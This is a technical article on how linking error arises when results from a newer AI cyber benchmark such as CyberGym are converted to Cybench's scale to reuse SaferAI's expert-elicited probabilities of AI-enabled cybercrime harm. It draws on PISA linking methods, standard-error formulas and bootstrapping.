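# Propagating linking error into elicited probabilities of AI-enabled harm

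## Harm probabilities tied to a benchmark, and what a change of benchmark does to them

Linking error is the error added to an estimate when analysts convert a result on one test to the scale of another. In research on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. Some researchers have asked experts how likely a particular harm would be if criminals had access to an AI model with a given result on a given benchmark. The experts' answers hold only for that benchmark. Once AI models have become too good for it and evaluators have moved to a harder one, anyone who wants to keep using the answers must convert results on the new benchmark to the scale of the old one, which introduces linking error.

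SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has run two studies of this kind on cybercrime. In both, experts gave estimates with reference to Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. A leading AI model solved about half of those tasks in autumn 2025. By spring 2026, the best models solved every task their developer tested them on.

### Risk as a chain of factors

A risk model traces a route from a source of danger to a harm and puts a number on each stage. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts the sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of actors who would try and the number of attempts each would make in a year, and they break the probability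 down into the steps an attacker has to complete.

As a made-up example, suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has three steps that each succeed half the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $125 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate of one step from 50% to 60%, the total rises by a fifth, to $150 million. Because the factors multiply, an error of a fifth in one probability also causes an error of a fifth in the total.

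For the world without AI, analysts can take many of these numbers from crime statistics and past cases. No such record exists for attackers who use an AI model that nobody has built yet, so SaferAI turned to expert judgement, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for accidents at power plants. The experts need to know how capable the imagined AI model is, and Murray and colleagues considered several ways of telling them. Red-teaming (specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) and uplift studies (people attempt a task with and without AI help) give the fullest evidence, but they are expensive and apply to one AI model, which soon becomes obsolete. Reports of real incidents are still too scarce. A benchmark is cheap, and evaluators can rerun it on every new release.

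The experts therefore estimate how likely the harmful step would be to succeed if an AI model could do every task on the benchmark up to a given one. Repeating the question for progressively harder tasks produces an elicited curve, which is an expert's or a panel's probability of the step succeeding as a function of the AI model's result on the benchmark. One round of questions can then serve for many AI models. This saves scarce expert time, since a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, and there are few of them.

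### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried the idea on one step of one scenario. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a cybercrime group that sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware, moves through the network and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. Their model of this attack has six components: the number of groups, the attempts per year, three probabilities of success and the damage. They asked experts to estimate only one of the probabilities, that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. They told the experts to assume that the phishing had already worked and that the group had full access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

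Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The difficulty of each exercise is measured by its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. First-solve times range from a few minutes to about a day, so it is convenient to count in doublings. A 40-minute task is one doubling above a 20-minute task, and an 80-minute task is two doublings above it. The pilot used five exercises that relate to malware and involve attack more than defence. In the easiest (7 minutes), the player searches a malicious script for hidden text. In the hardest (330 minutes, or 5.6 doublings more), the player gets past a web firewall and runs code on the server behind it.

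For each exercise, the experts had to assume that it was the hardest one the LLM could solve, and estimate the probability that the criminals would succeed in creating malware with the LLM's help. They were given a starting point of 25%, which professional forecasters in another study had estimated for a group without an LLM.

The online workshop lasted two hours. The organisers split the experts into two groups, A and B, and separated colleagues from the same institution. The experts spent fifteen minutes on each task. They read a description, entered a first estimate with a short reason, saw and discussed the other estimates in their group, and then entered a second estimate. SaferAI followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the group doesn't have to agree. The discussion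 did clear up some misunderstandings. For example, one member of group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%.

Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted. Two of them could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded two of the seven who had misread the question, as conversations after the workshop confirmed. The appendix also lists seven experts, but only five have a full set of answers, and the other two stop after the second task. By that count, the two with incomplete answers are the people who left early, and the two excluded experts do not seem to appear.

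The second-round estimates, in percent, were as follows. The last column is the plain average of the five experts who answered throughout.

| Task | First-solve time | Doublings above easiest | A: 1 | A: 2 | A: 3 | A: 4 | B: 5 | B: 6 | B: 7 | Average of 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 0 | 28 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 25.5 | 30 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 2.6 | 45 | 41 | 35 | 45 | 27 | 28 | 28 | 36.0 |
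| Unbreakable | 123 min | 4.1 | 40 | – | 32 | 45 | 30 | – | 30 | 35.4 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 5.1 | 60 | – | 55 | 60 | 33 | – | 33 | 48.2 |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 5.6 | 70 | – | 70 | 75 | 38 | – | 38 | 58.2 |

The two groups started close together but ended far apart. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an LLM that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. The prevailing view in group B was that real malware development is messy and interconnected, that exercises test isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use an LLM well. These are real disagreements about the world, but the workshop probably sharpened them. On the last task, one member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to consider how closely the exercise resembles a real network and give less weight to its difficulty. The five participants had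 talked in two separate rooms for most of two hours, so their opinions were not independent.

The average also dips slightly at Unbreakable, although that task took the fastest human team three times as long as Network Tools. Expert 1 called it more tedious than creative and lowered the estimate from 45% to 40%. First-solve time is therefore only a rough guide to what the experts found impressive. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimates each time, and several were unsure whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. SaferAI's later methodology defines it as succeeding more than nine times out of ten.

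Murray and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the estimates. In their summary, LLMs of the time raised the probability of success from 25% to 30–35%, and LLMs that saturated Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. They meant the curve to show the trend rather than precise values, but suggested using it to make rough estimates for future models from their Cybench scores.

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, which complicates any further work with these numbers. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which have no upper or lower limit. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, the pilot's baseline of 25% has −1.10, and 75% has +1.10. The same step in log-odds changes a middling probability much more than an extreme one. Adding 1 to the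 log-odds raises 25% to 48%, but 90% only to 96%.

### From one step to nine risk models

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the approach to whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the best-equipped states. Each model combines the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability of success and the damage per attack into an expected annual loss in dollars. The team divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines on a network.

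These models use two benchmarks as proxies for AI capability. Cybench mainly informs the factors that involve cryptography or creative tool use. The factors that involve exploiting live systems draw on BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards to the people who found them.

Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine models, that of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer alone, discuss one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The workload explains the low number, since ten factors and five benchmark tasks meant 50 estimates per person per round. Each estimate had four parts: a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two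 values.

For the other eight models, the researchers had an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities came within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human experts', by as much as 70%. Murray and colleagues point out that the eight models based only on simulated experts may therefore understate the total risk.

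A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the factors. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, multiplied the values to get an annual loss, and repeated this many times. The losses form a distribution whose width reflects how unsure the experts were and how much they disagreed. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

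To apply the experts' estimates to a real AI model, someone has to decide where it stands on the benchmark, which takes some guesswork even without a change of benchmark. Developers usually publish the percentage of tasks solved, whereas the experts answered questions about the hardest task a model could solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that its developer, Anthropic, could run, or about 20. Murray and colleagues assumed it would have failed the tasks left out, which made 20 out of 42 (the online version of Cybench has two extra tasks), or 48%. They then treated the model as if it had solved the 20 easiest. The hardest of those has a first-solve time of 45 minutes, but the human experts had not given estimates for that task. The nearest easier task they had considered has a first-solve time of 11 minutes. In the ransomware model, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability is therefore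 two doublings of first-solve time lower than its score suggests.

Two other ways of reading the published scores led to the same 11-minute task, which the researchers took as a sign of consistency. But with only five tasks to choose from, quite different readings can easily lead to the same one.

### How Cybench stopped separating AI models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. SaferAI was aware of this problem, and the methodology of Murray and colleagues allows only benchmarks on which the leading models still score well below the maximum. Cybench met that condition when they chose it.

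Early Cybench results left plenty of room for improvement. Without guidance, none of the eight models in the original 2024 study solved a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, according to Murray and colleagues. In December 2024, the American and British government institutes that test AI models published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that compared five models on Cybench tasks. All five reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first-solve times up to 32 minutes, but only a few of the tasks with longer times. Leading models scored about 20% on the whole benchmark in early 2025, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the 55% described above.

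*Section 3*, an online transcription of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists single-attempt success rates on Cybench of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 in February and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on April 7. Cybench thus went from half solved to fully solved in about four to six months, and Anthropic no longer considers it informative enough about the most capable models.

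The exact month is somewhat uncertain. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary on the February card, reports that Opus 4.6 scored about 100% at "pass@30", a measure that normally counts a task as solved if any one of 30 attempts succeeds. That is much weaker than solving the task every time, and it would not meet SaferAI's nine-in-ten standard. The accounts agree that Mythos Preview had a perfect success rate across all trials, so April 2026 is the safe date. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons, so "fully solved" refers only to those 35.

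These are a developer's tests of its own models, but the difficulty was not limited to one company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum. A reader of those scores could easily have missed that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

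Evaluators have moved to harder tests. One is CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks where an AI model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also tested whether its models could exploit the Firefox 147 browser, according to the newsletter kenhuangus. Epoch AI points to ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer benchmarks on which models can still improve substantially, and reports large gaps between models on its own index of cyber capability, the Cyber-ECI. None of these tests uses Cybench's scale of first-solve times. CyberGym may not stay useful for long either if scores keep rising at this rate.

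### Getting back to the old scale

The natural repair is a link, a fitted function that translates results on the new benchmark to the scale of the old one. Analysts can estimate it from overlap models (AI models measured on both benchmarks) or from anchor tasks (tasks that appear in both). The link converts a model's result on the new benchmark to an old-scale equivalent, the result the model would be expected to have on the old one. For the SaferAI pilot, this would be a first-solve time in minutes, and the analyst would read the harm probability off the elicited curve at that time.

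Linking error is the difference between the estimated old-scale equivalent and the true one, whatever the cause. In the pilot, Unbreakable and Just Another Pickle Jail lie almost exactly one doubling apart, and the experts' average rises from 35% to 48% between them. If the link placed an AI model one doubling too low in that region, the harm probability would be about 13 percentage points too low, even if every expert had judged perfectly.

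We cannot observe the linking error for a particular model, but we can estimate how large such errors tend to be. The standard error of linking is the standard deviation that the fitted link would have at a given point if we refitted it to many fresh samples of models and tasks, keeping the form of the link fixed. It leaves out the possibility that the form itself is wrong, so it covers only part of the linking error.

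If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it will contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. In an invented example, the estimated probability is 40%, or −0.41 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.4 in log-odds. The interval runs from −1.19 to 0.38 in log-odds, which converts to 23% to 59%, and extends slightly further above the estimate than below it.

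Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have perfect scores on Cybench, although they are 16 percentage points apart on CyberGym. Their Cybench scores therefore place them only somewhere at or beyond the top of the scale. The pilot's experts gave no estimates for anything harder than a 330-minute task, although Cybench includes one of about 24 hours, roughly four times as long. To apply the experts' probabilities to either model, an analyst needs to know the model's position in first-solve time. A link between the benchmarks would have to recover that position, because it can't be found by running Cybench again.

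## Fitting the link and computing its standard error

Analysts can estimate a link from overlap models, anchor tasks, or a single statistical model fitted to many benchmarks at once. In each case, the link depends on which models and tasks happened to be available, and the standard error of linking has to reflect this.

### Models measured on both benchmarks

The most direct method needs only a list of overlap models and their results on each benchmark. The analyst plots each model's position on the old scale against its result on the new benchmark and fits a line through the points. For the SaferAI pilot, the vertical axis would show first-solve time in doublings, and the horizontal axis could show the CyberGym result. To place a new model on the old scale, the analyst reads the height of the line at that model's CyberGym result.

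Overlap models can be scarce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 benchmarks with the "time horizons" that the evaluation organisation METR measures for AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, so it resembles first-solve time. For 20 of the benchmarks, fewer than five models also had a time horizon. Among the other 18, the median R² was 0.62, so a typical benchmark accounted for about 62% of the variation in (log) time horizons. R² was 0.97 for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only about ten models had both results, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are easy to get with so little data.

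The scores can also change. One published CyberGym score for Opus 4.6 is 66.6%, but Epoch AI uses 74%, following a note in Anthropic's system card for the later Opus 4.7. Using 74% narrows the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview from 16 percentage points to 9. Random errors in the new-benchmark scores also make the fitted line too flat, because they spread the points out horizontally.

### Tasks that appear in both

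Education researchers usually link tests through shared questions. The best-known case is PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests 15-year-olds about every three years. *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education* (Monseur and Berezner, 2007) describes how PISA put its 2003 reading results on the 2000 scale. The 2003 test reused 28 of the 138 questions from 2000. Analysts estimated each question's difficulty from the 2003 answers. They then used these difficulties to rescore the 2000 students on the 28 shared questions only, and compared the new scores with the original ones. Because the students and their answers were the same, the analysts attributed any difference in the average or spread of the scores to the change of scale. They found a linear conversion that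 removed the difference and applied it to the 2003 students' scores.

AI evaluators could do the same by including some old tasks in a new benchmark, but those anchor tasks must be ones that some models solve and others don't. The leading models now solve every Cybench task that Anthropic runs, so Cybench tasks can serve as anchors only for weaker models. The test conditions must also stay the same. OpenAI changed the setup of its capture-the-flag test between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI keeps the results from before and after the change separate.

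### One fit over many benchmarks

Two benchmarks may have few models in common and still be connected through others. If some models took tests A and B, and different models took B and C, we can compare A with C. Ho and colleagues use this to place models and benchmarks on one scale, with the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b(C_m − D_b) is 1, the model scores 73%, and if it is 3, 95%. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

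The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including Cybench. This is about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method works only if each model connects several benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low capabilities. They then chose C, D and α to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

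The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. This leaves 253 quantities to estimate: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two fixed values.

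The formula also contains a link between any two of the benchmarks. Solving it for the capability of a model with a known score on the new benchmark, and putting the answer into the formula for the old one, gives

log-odds(old score) = α_old (D_new − D_old) + (α_old/α_new) × log-odds(new score).

The link between scores on the two benchmarks is a straight line in log-odds. In an invented example, the old benchmark has difficulty 1 and slope 2, and the new one has difficulty 2 and slope 1. A score of 27% on the new benchmark then corresponds to 50% on the old one, 50% corresponds to 88%, and 73% corresponds to 98%.

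For the SaferAI pilot, the analyst would still have to turn a percentage on Cybench into a first-solve time, which raises the difficulties described earlier. It may be better to link the capability scale directly to task length, as Ho and colleagues did with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. R² was 0.85, higher than for most single benchmarks. On that line, one unit of capability corresponds to 5.3 doublings of the time horizon.

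A single number per model doesn't capture how its performance varies across benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. These differences are the scatter of individual models around the link. In cross-validation, which tests the fit on scores not used to produce it, the typical error was about ten percentage points.

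### Epoch's Cyber ECI

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), now calculated from 41 benchmarks. Hardly any of them test hacking, so the Cyber ECI is a separate index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the procedure. Epoch AI first adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general ones and fits the formula above to all of them, which gives each cyber benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It then holds those values fixed and re-estimates each AI model's capability from its cyber results alone. Finally, it rescales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and computes a 90% interval by resampling.

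The Cyber ECI could serve as the new scale in SaferAI's case. Its first version, from June 2026, included roughly fifteen benchmarks, among them Cybench, CyberGym and tests that the best models are still far from completing. An analyst could therefore place Mythos Preview on the index without relying on its perfect Cybench score, but would still have to fit a link from index points to first-solve time, using models whose position on both is known.

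Such a link would hold only for the version of the index used to fit it. Epoch AI notes that values on the general ECI can shift when new results come in, even for models with no new results, and the Cyber ECI is also fitted jointly. The two reference models also make each specialised index rise at about the same pace as the general one, so Epoch AI advises against using the specialised indices to study long-term trends. Models can still be compared within the Cyber ECI, but the number of points per doubling of first-solve time would be specific to this index.

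The index also depends on judgements about the highest possible score on each benchmark. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks have descriptions that are too vague, so it treats 95% as the maximum, though it suspects the real maximum is lower. The 83.1% reported for Mythos Preview therefore counts as 87.5%. For ExploitGym, Epoch AI assumes a maximum of 65%, because the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow the attack the test requires. The resulting positions on the index are fairly uncertain. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

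### Scores near the ceiling

A score measures a model's capability most precisely in the middle of the S-shaped curve, where the curve is steep and a small difference in capability clearly changes the score. Near 0% and 100%, the curve is almost flat, so models with very different capabilities get nearly the same score.

A simple calculation with Epoch AI's public code gives a rough size for this effect. It assumes that a benchmark measures capability well only within a certain range. A model that scores 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath would have an estimated capability of 161.6 ± 0.75 ECI points. At a score of 95%, the estimate would be 176 ± 4 points, with a margin about five times as wide.

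The margin is the typical distance between actual and predicted scores, divided by the steepness of the curve. For a score p, the steepness is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The curve is therefore 5.3 times as steep at 50% as at 95%, so the margin grows from 0.75 points at 50% to 4 points at 95%. At 99% it is about 19 points, and at 100% it has no upper limit.

These margins are probably too wide near the ceiling, because the calculation assumes that scores vary around the curve by the same amount everywhere, when they vary less near the ends. If luck in solving individual tasks were the only source of error, the margin at 95% would be 2.3 times the margin at 50%, or about 1.7 points. However, the calculation also treats the benchmark's difficulty and slope as known, although both are estimates, which tends to make the margins too narrow.

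Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have perfect scores on Cybench, so they are of almost no use as overlap models for a link to it. If the analyst enters them at the top of the scale, they pull the upper end of the line down. If the analyst leaves them out, all the remaining overlap models are weaker than the models the link is supposed to place, and the analyst has to extend the line beyond the data.

New benchmarks have a similar problem at the other end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the curve's flat lower part. If a benchmark's difficulty is set too high and the rest of the fit is right, any model placed by its score on that benchmark will seem more capable than it is. The model's old-scale equivalent and the estimated probability of harm will then be too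 high as well.

### The error from the choice of tasks

The standard error of linking has two parts, one from the choice of models and one from the choice of tasks, and they need separate calculations. Ten times as many overlap models would make the fitted line more stable but would not reduce the error from the choice of tasks. If CyberGym's creators had picked other vulnerabilities, the results of all models might have moved up or down together, and the plot would not show this.

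Until 2012, PISA estimated the error from the choice of tasks with a short formula. After linking two rounds of the test, each anchor task has two estimates of its difficulty, and the difference between them is its shift. Tasks shift because of small changes in wording, a different position in the test or changes in what schools teach. The standard error is

SE(tasks) = (standard deviation of the shifts)/√L,

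where L is the number of anchor tasks. As an invented example, if the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and there are 20 anchor tasks, the standard error is 0.5/√20 = 0.11 doublings.

For PISA reading between 2000 and 2003, the 28 shifts had a variance of 0.0475 in log-odds. The formula gives √(0.0475/28) = 0.041, or 3.75 points on PISA's scale. That scale has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

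Monseur and Berezner argue that this standard error was too low. The formula assumes that every question shifts independently, but the 28 questions belonged to eight units, each based on a single text or other material, and questions about the same text tend to shift together. When they allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.041 to 0.062. The same could happen with hacking tasks, since Cybench takes its 40 exercises from only four competitions. If half of the variance in the invented example lay between competitions, the standard error for 20 anchor tasks spread evenly over the four would be 0.19 doublings instead of 0.11.

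The linking error also varied by country, from 6.4 points for Iceland to 19.9 for Mexico. Monseur and Berezner repeated the link eight times, leaving out a different unit each time, and computed each country's standard error from the changes in its result. The OECD had reported the fall in Japan's average from 522 to 498 as highly significant, but with a linking error of 13.9 points it no longer was. A country's result depends more on which texts are in the test if its students find certain texts unusually hard. We might expect the same of an AI developer whose models are unusually good at certain kinds of task.

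Monseur and Berezner take the view that linking error remains even if the new test includes every old task, because those tasks represent a much larger set that the test could have contained. By that reasoning, a new benchmark that included all 40 Cybench tasks would still have a linking error.

The formula cannot detect a shift in difficulty that all anchor tasks share, since it measures only how much the shifts differ between tasks. This may be a bigger problem for AI evaluations than for school tests. If solutions to the old tasks have spread online and into training data, all the anchor tasks become easier for newer models, and this appears in the link as a gain in capability.

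### What PISA has done since 2015

PISA changed how it calculates link error in 2015. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) explains that analysts now recalculate every country's average from an earlier round with the newer scaling and compare the results with the averages published at the time. The link error is the spread of the differences across countries, calculated with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot distort.

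For comparisons between PISA 2015 and PISA 2018, the link error was 3.93 points in reading, 2.33 in mathematics and 1.51 in science. Even if PISA had tested every student in a country, a change in its reading average of less than about 7.7 points (1.96 × 3.93) would not have been statistically significant. The link error in reading was 7.77 points between 2003 and 2018, but 4.04 over the longer period from 2000 to 2018.

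These figures are similar in size to the 3.75 points from 2003 but measure something different. The old formula estimates how much a result would change with a different choice of tasks, while the new method shows how much the change of scaling shifted countries relative to one another. Because the new measure is a spread, it would miss a change that moved all countries by the same amount. According to Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA*, the new method does not generalise the old one and reflects other kinds of uncertainty and error in the model. The older formula is the better starting point for an analyst who wants to know how much a result depends on the tasks in a new benchmark.

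PISA also treats its link error as the same for a score of 400 as for one of 600. For AI models near the top of a scale this is doubtful. Robitzsch (2023), in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*, extended the older formula to the two-parameter model, in which each task has a slope as well as a difficulty, like the benchmarks in the formula of Ho and colleagues. For the average ability of a group, the linking error is

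LE = √{[τ_b² + (μ − b̄)² τ_a² − 2(μ − b̄) τ_ab]/I}.

Here I is the number of anchor tasks, μ is the group's average ability and b̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks. τ_b and τ_a are the standard deviations of the shifts in difficulty and in the logarithm of the slope, and τ_ab is their covariance. When the group's average ability equals the average difficulty, μ − b̄ is zero and the formula reduces to the old one. The further apart they are, the more the shifts in slope matter. With 20 anchor tasks and τ_b = 0.5 as before, and with τ_a = 0.25 and τ_ab = 0, the error is 0.11 when ability matches difficulty and 0.20 when the group is three units above the tasks.

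Robitzsch also showed that τ_b/√I is a lower limit on the linking error of two common methods. One keeps the old task difficulties fixed and the other fits both tests together. Both weight tasks unequally, and tasks that nearly everyone solves are among those that get little weight. If ten of the 20 anchor tasks had a fifth of the weight of the other ten, the error would be 0.13 instead of 0.11.

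### The error from the choice of models

For the choice of models, we can derive the standard error from the line through the overlap models. Suppose that model i has the old-scale position

y_i = a + b x_i + e_i,

where x_i is its result on the new benchmark and e_i is its scatter around the line. The scatter is independent from model to model and has the standard deviation s. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages (x̄, ȳ), so its height at any x is ȳ + b̂(x − x̄), where b̂ is the estimated slope.

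This height can be wrong because the average ȳ is off or because the slope is off. The average of n models has a variance of s²/n. The slope has a variance of s²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (x_i − x̄)², and an error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. The errors in the average and the slope are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

SE(x) = s √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx).

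In an example with invented numbers, 24 overlap models have a scatter of s = 1 doubling of first-solve time. We measure results on the new benchmark in units of their own standard deviation (SD), so Sxx is 23. The table gives the standard error at increasing distances above the average overlap model. For the last column, we add s², the variance from one model's scatter, to the squared standard error before taking the square root.

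| Distance above the average model | Standard error of the line (doublings) | With one model's scatter (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 1 SD | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| 2 SD | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| 3 SD | 0.66 | 1.20 |

At three standard deviations from the centre, the standard error of the line is more than three times as large as at the centre. A leading model is in this position once the old benchmark is saturated, because its strongest predecessors have perfect scores on that benchmark and can't help determine the upper end of the line.

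The formula assumes that the link is a straight line and that the models are independent. Many overlap models come from the same few developers and share training data and methods, so they tend to deviate from the line in the same direction. As a result, 24 models may provide only as much information as a considerably smaller number of independent ones. Resampling whole families of models can account for this.

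### Adding up the error for one model

Robitzsch combines the error from sampling test-takers (SE) and the error from the choice of tasks (LE) into a "total error", √(SE² + LE²). In education research, "linking error" often means only LE. For AI, the test-takers are the overlap models. With the invented figures above, the total error is √(0.20² + 0.11²) = 0.23 doublings at the centre of the data. Three standard deviations higher, it is 0.67 doublings, almost all of it from the choice of models.

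Robitzsch points out that the two parts can overlap. The difficulty of an anchor task is an estimate, so some of its apparent shift is noise from the sample of test-takers, and analysts should subtract that noise first. This correction is small with thousands of students but would be large with 24 AI models. If half of the models solve a task, chance alone makes its difficulty uncertain by about 0.4 in log-odds, whereas the shifts in PISA reading had a standard deviation of 0.22.

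Whether to include the scatter depends on whether the analyst is estimating for one model or for an average of several. The harm probability for one particular model, such as Mythos Preview, should include it, because that model may be better or worse at Cybench-style exercises than its result on the new benchmark suggests. The standard error in the illustration is then 1.20 doublings. For the average position of all models with a certain score, which an analyst might use to decide at which score a safety rule should apply, the individual deviations cancel out and the standard error is 0.66. For the average of four unrelated models, a quarter of the scatter variance remains and the standard error is 0.83.

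Including the scatter makes the interval much wider. Suppose the link places a model at a first-solve time of four hours, three standard deviations above the average overlap model. With 24 overlap models, a 95% interval extends 2.07 standard errors in each direction, rather than the usual 1.96, because s is also an estimate. The interval runs from about an hour and a half to ten hours without scatter, and from 43 minutes to 22 hours with it. With 96 overlap models instead of 24, the standard error of the line would fall from 0.66 to 0.32 doublings, but the total for a single model would fall only from 1.20 to 1.05, because adding models doesn't reduce the scatter.

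Some of the scatter may not belong in the total even for a single model. Results on the old benchmark depend partly on luck, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 1 doubling and luck alone has one of 0.5, the real differences between models have a standard deviation of √(1² − 0.5²) = 0.87, and the total falls from 1.20 to 1.09. Evaluators can estimate the scatter due to luck by running the same model several times.

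The experts' answers can also be interpreted in two ways. Taken literally, SaferAI's question was about a model that can solve certain Cybench exercises, so a model's particular strengths and weaknesses on Cybench count in full. But an expert may have taken the exercises as a sign of general hacking ability. In that case, skill specific to Cybench has little bearing on the danger, and adding all of the scatter would overstate the uncertainty.

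## Bootstrapping over a few dozen frontier models

The short formula for the standard error of a line assumes independent models and a very simple link. Neither assumption holds when an analyst estimates hundreds of difficulties, slopes and capabilities together, using several models from each developer. With the bootstrap, the analyst instead treats the overlap models as a stand-in for all the models that might have existed, repeatedly draws new samples from them, and records how much the link changes. This takes little effort, but with a few dozen closely related models the resulting estimate of linking error can be badly wrong.

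### The procedure

Suppose an analyst has 24 overlap models, as in the earlier illustration, and wants to convert a new model's result on the new benchmark to the old scale. The bootstrap has five steps.

1. Draw 24 models at random from the 24, with replacement. Some will come up twice or more, and on average about nine will not come up at all.
2. Refit the whole link to this sample. If the original link took several stages, such as estimating the benchmarks' difficulties and then fitting a line to first-solve time, repeat every stage.
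3. Restore the scale constraint, which is the convention that fixes the zero and the unit of the capability scale.
4. Convert the new model's result with the refitted link and record the old-scale equivalent.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a few thousand times.

Each pass produces one replicate. The standard deviation of the replicates estimates the standard error of linking. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the replicates leaves a 95% percentile interval. To include the new model's own scatter, the analyst adds a randomly drawn deviation from the line to each replicate.

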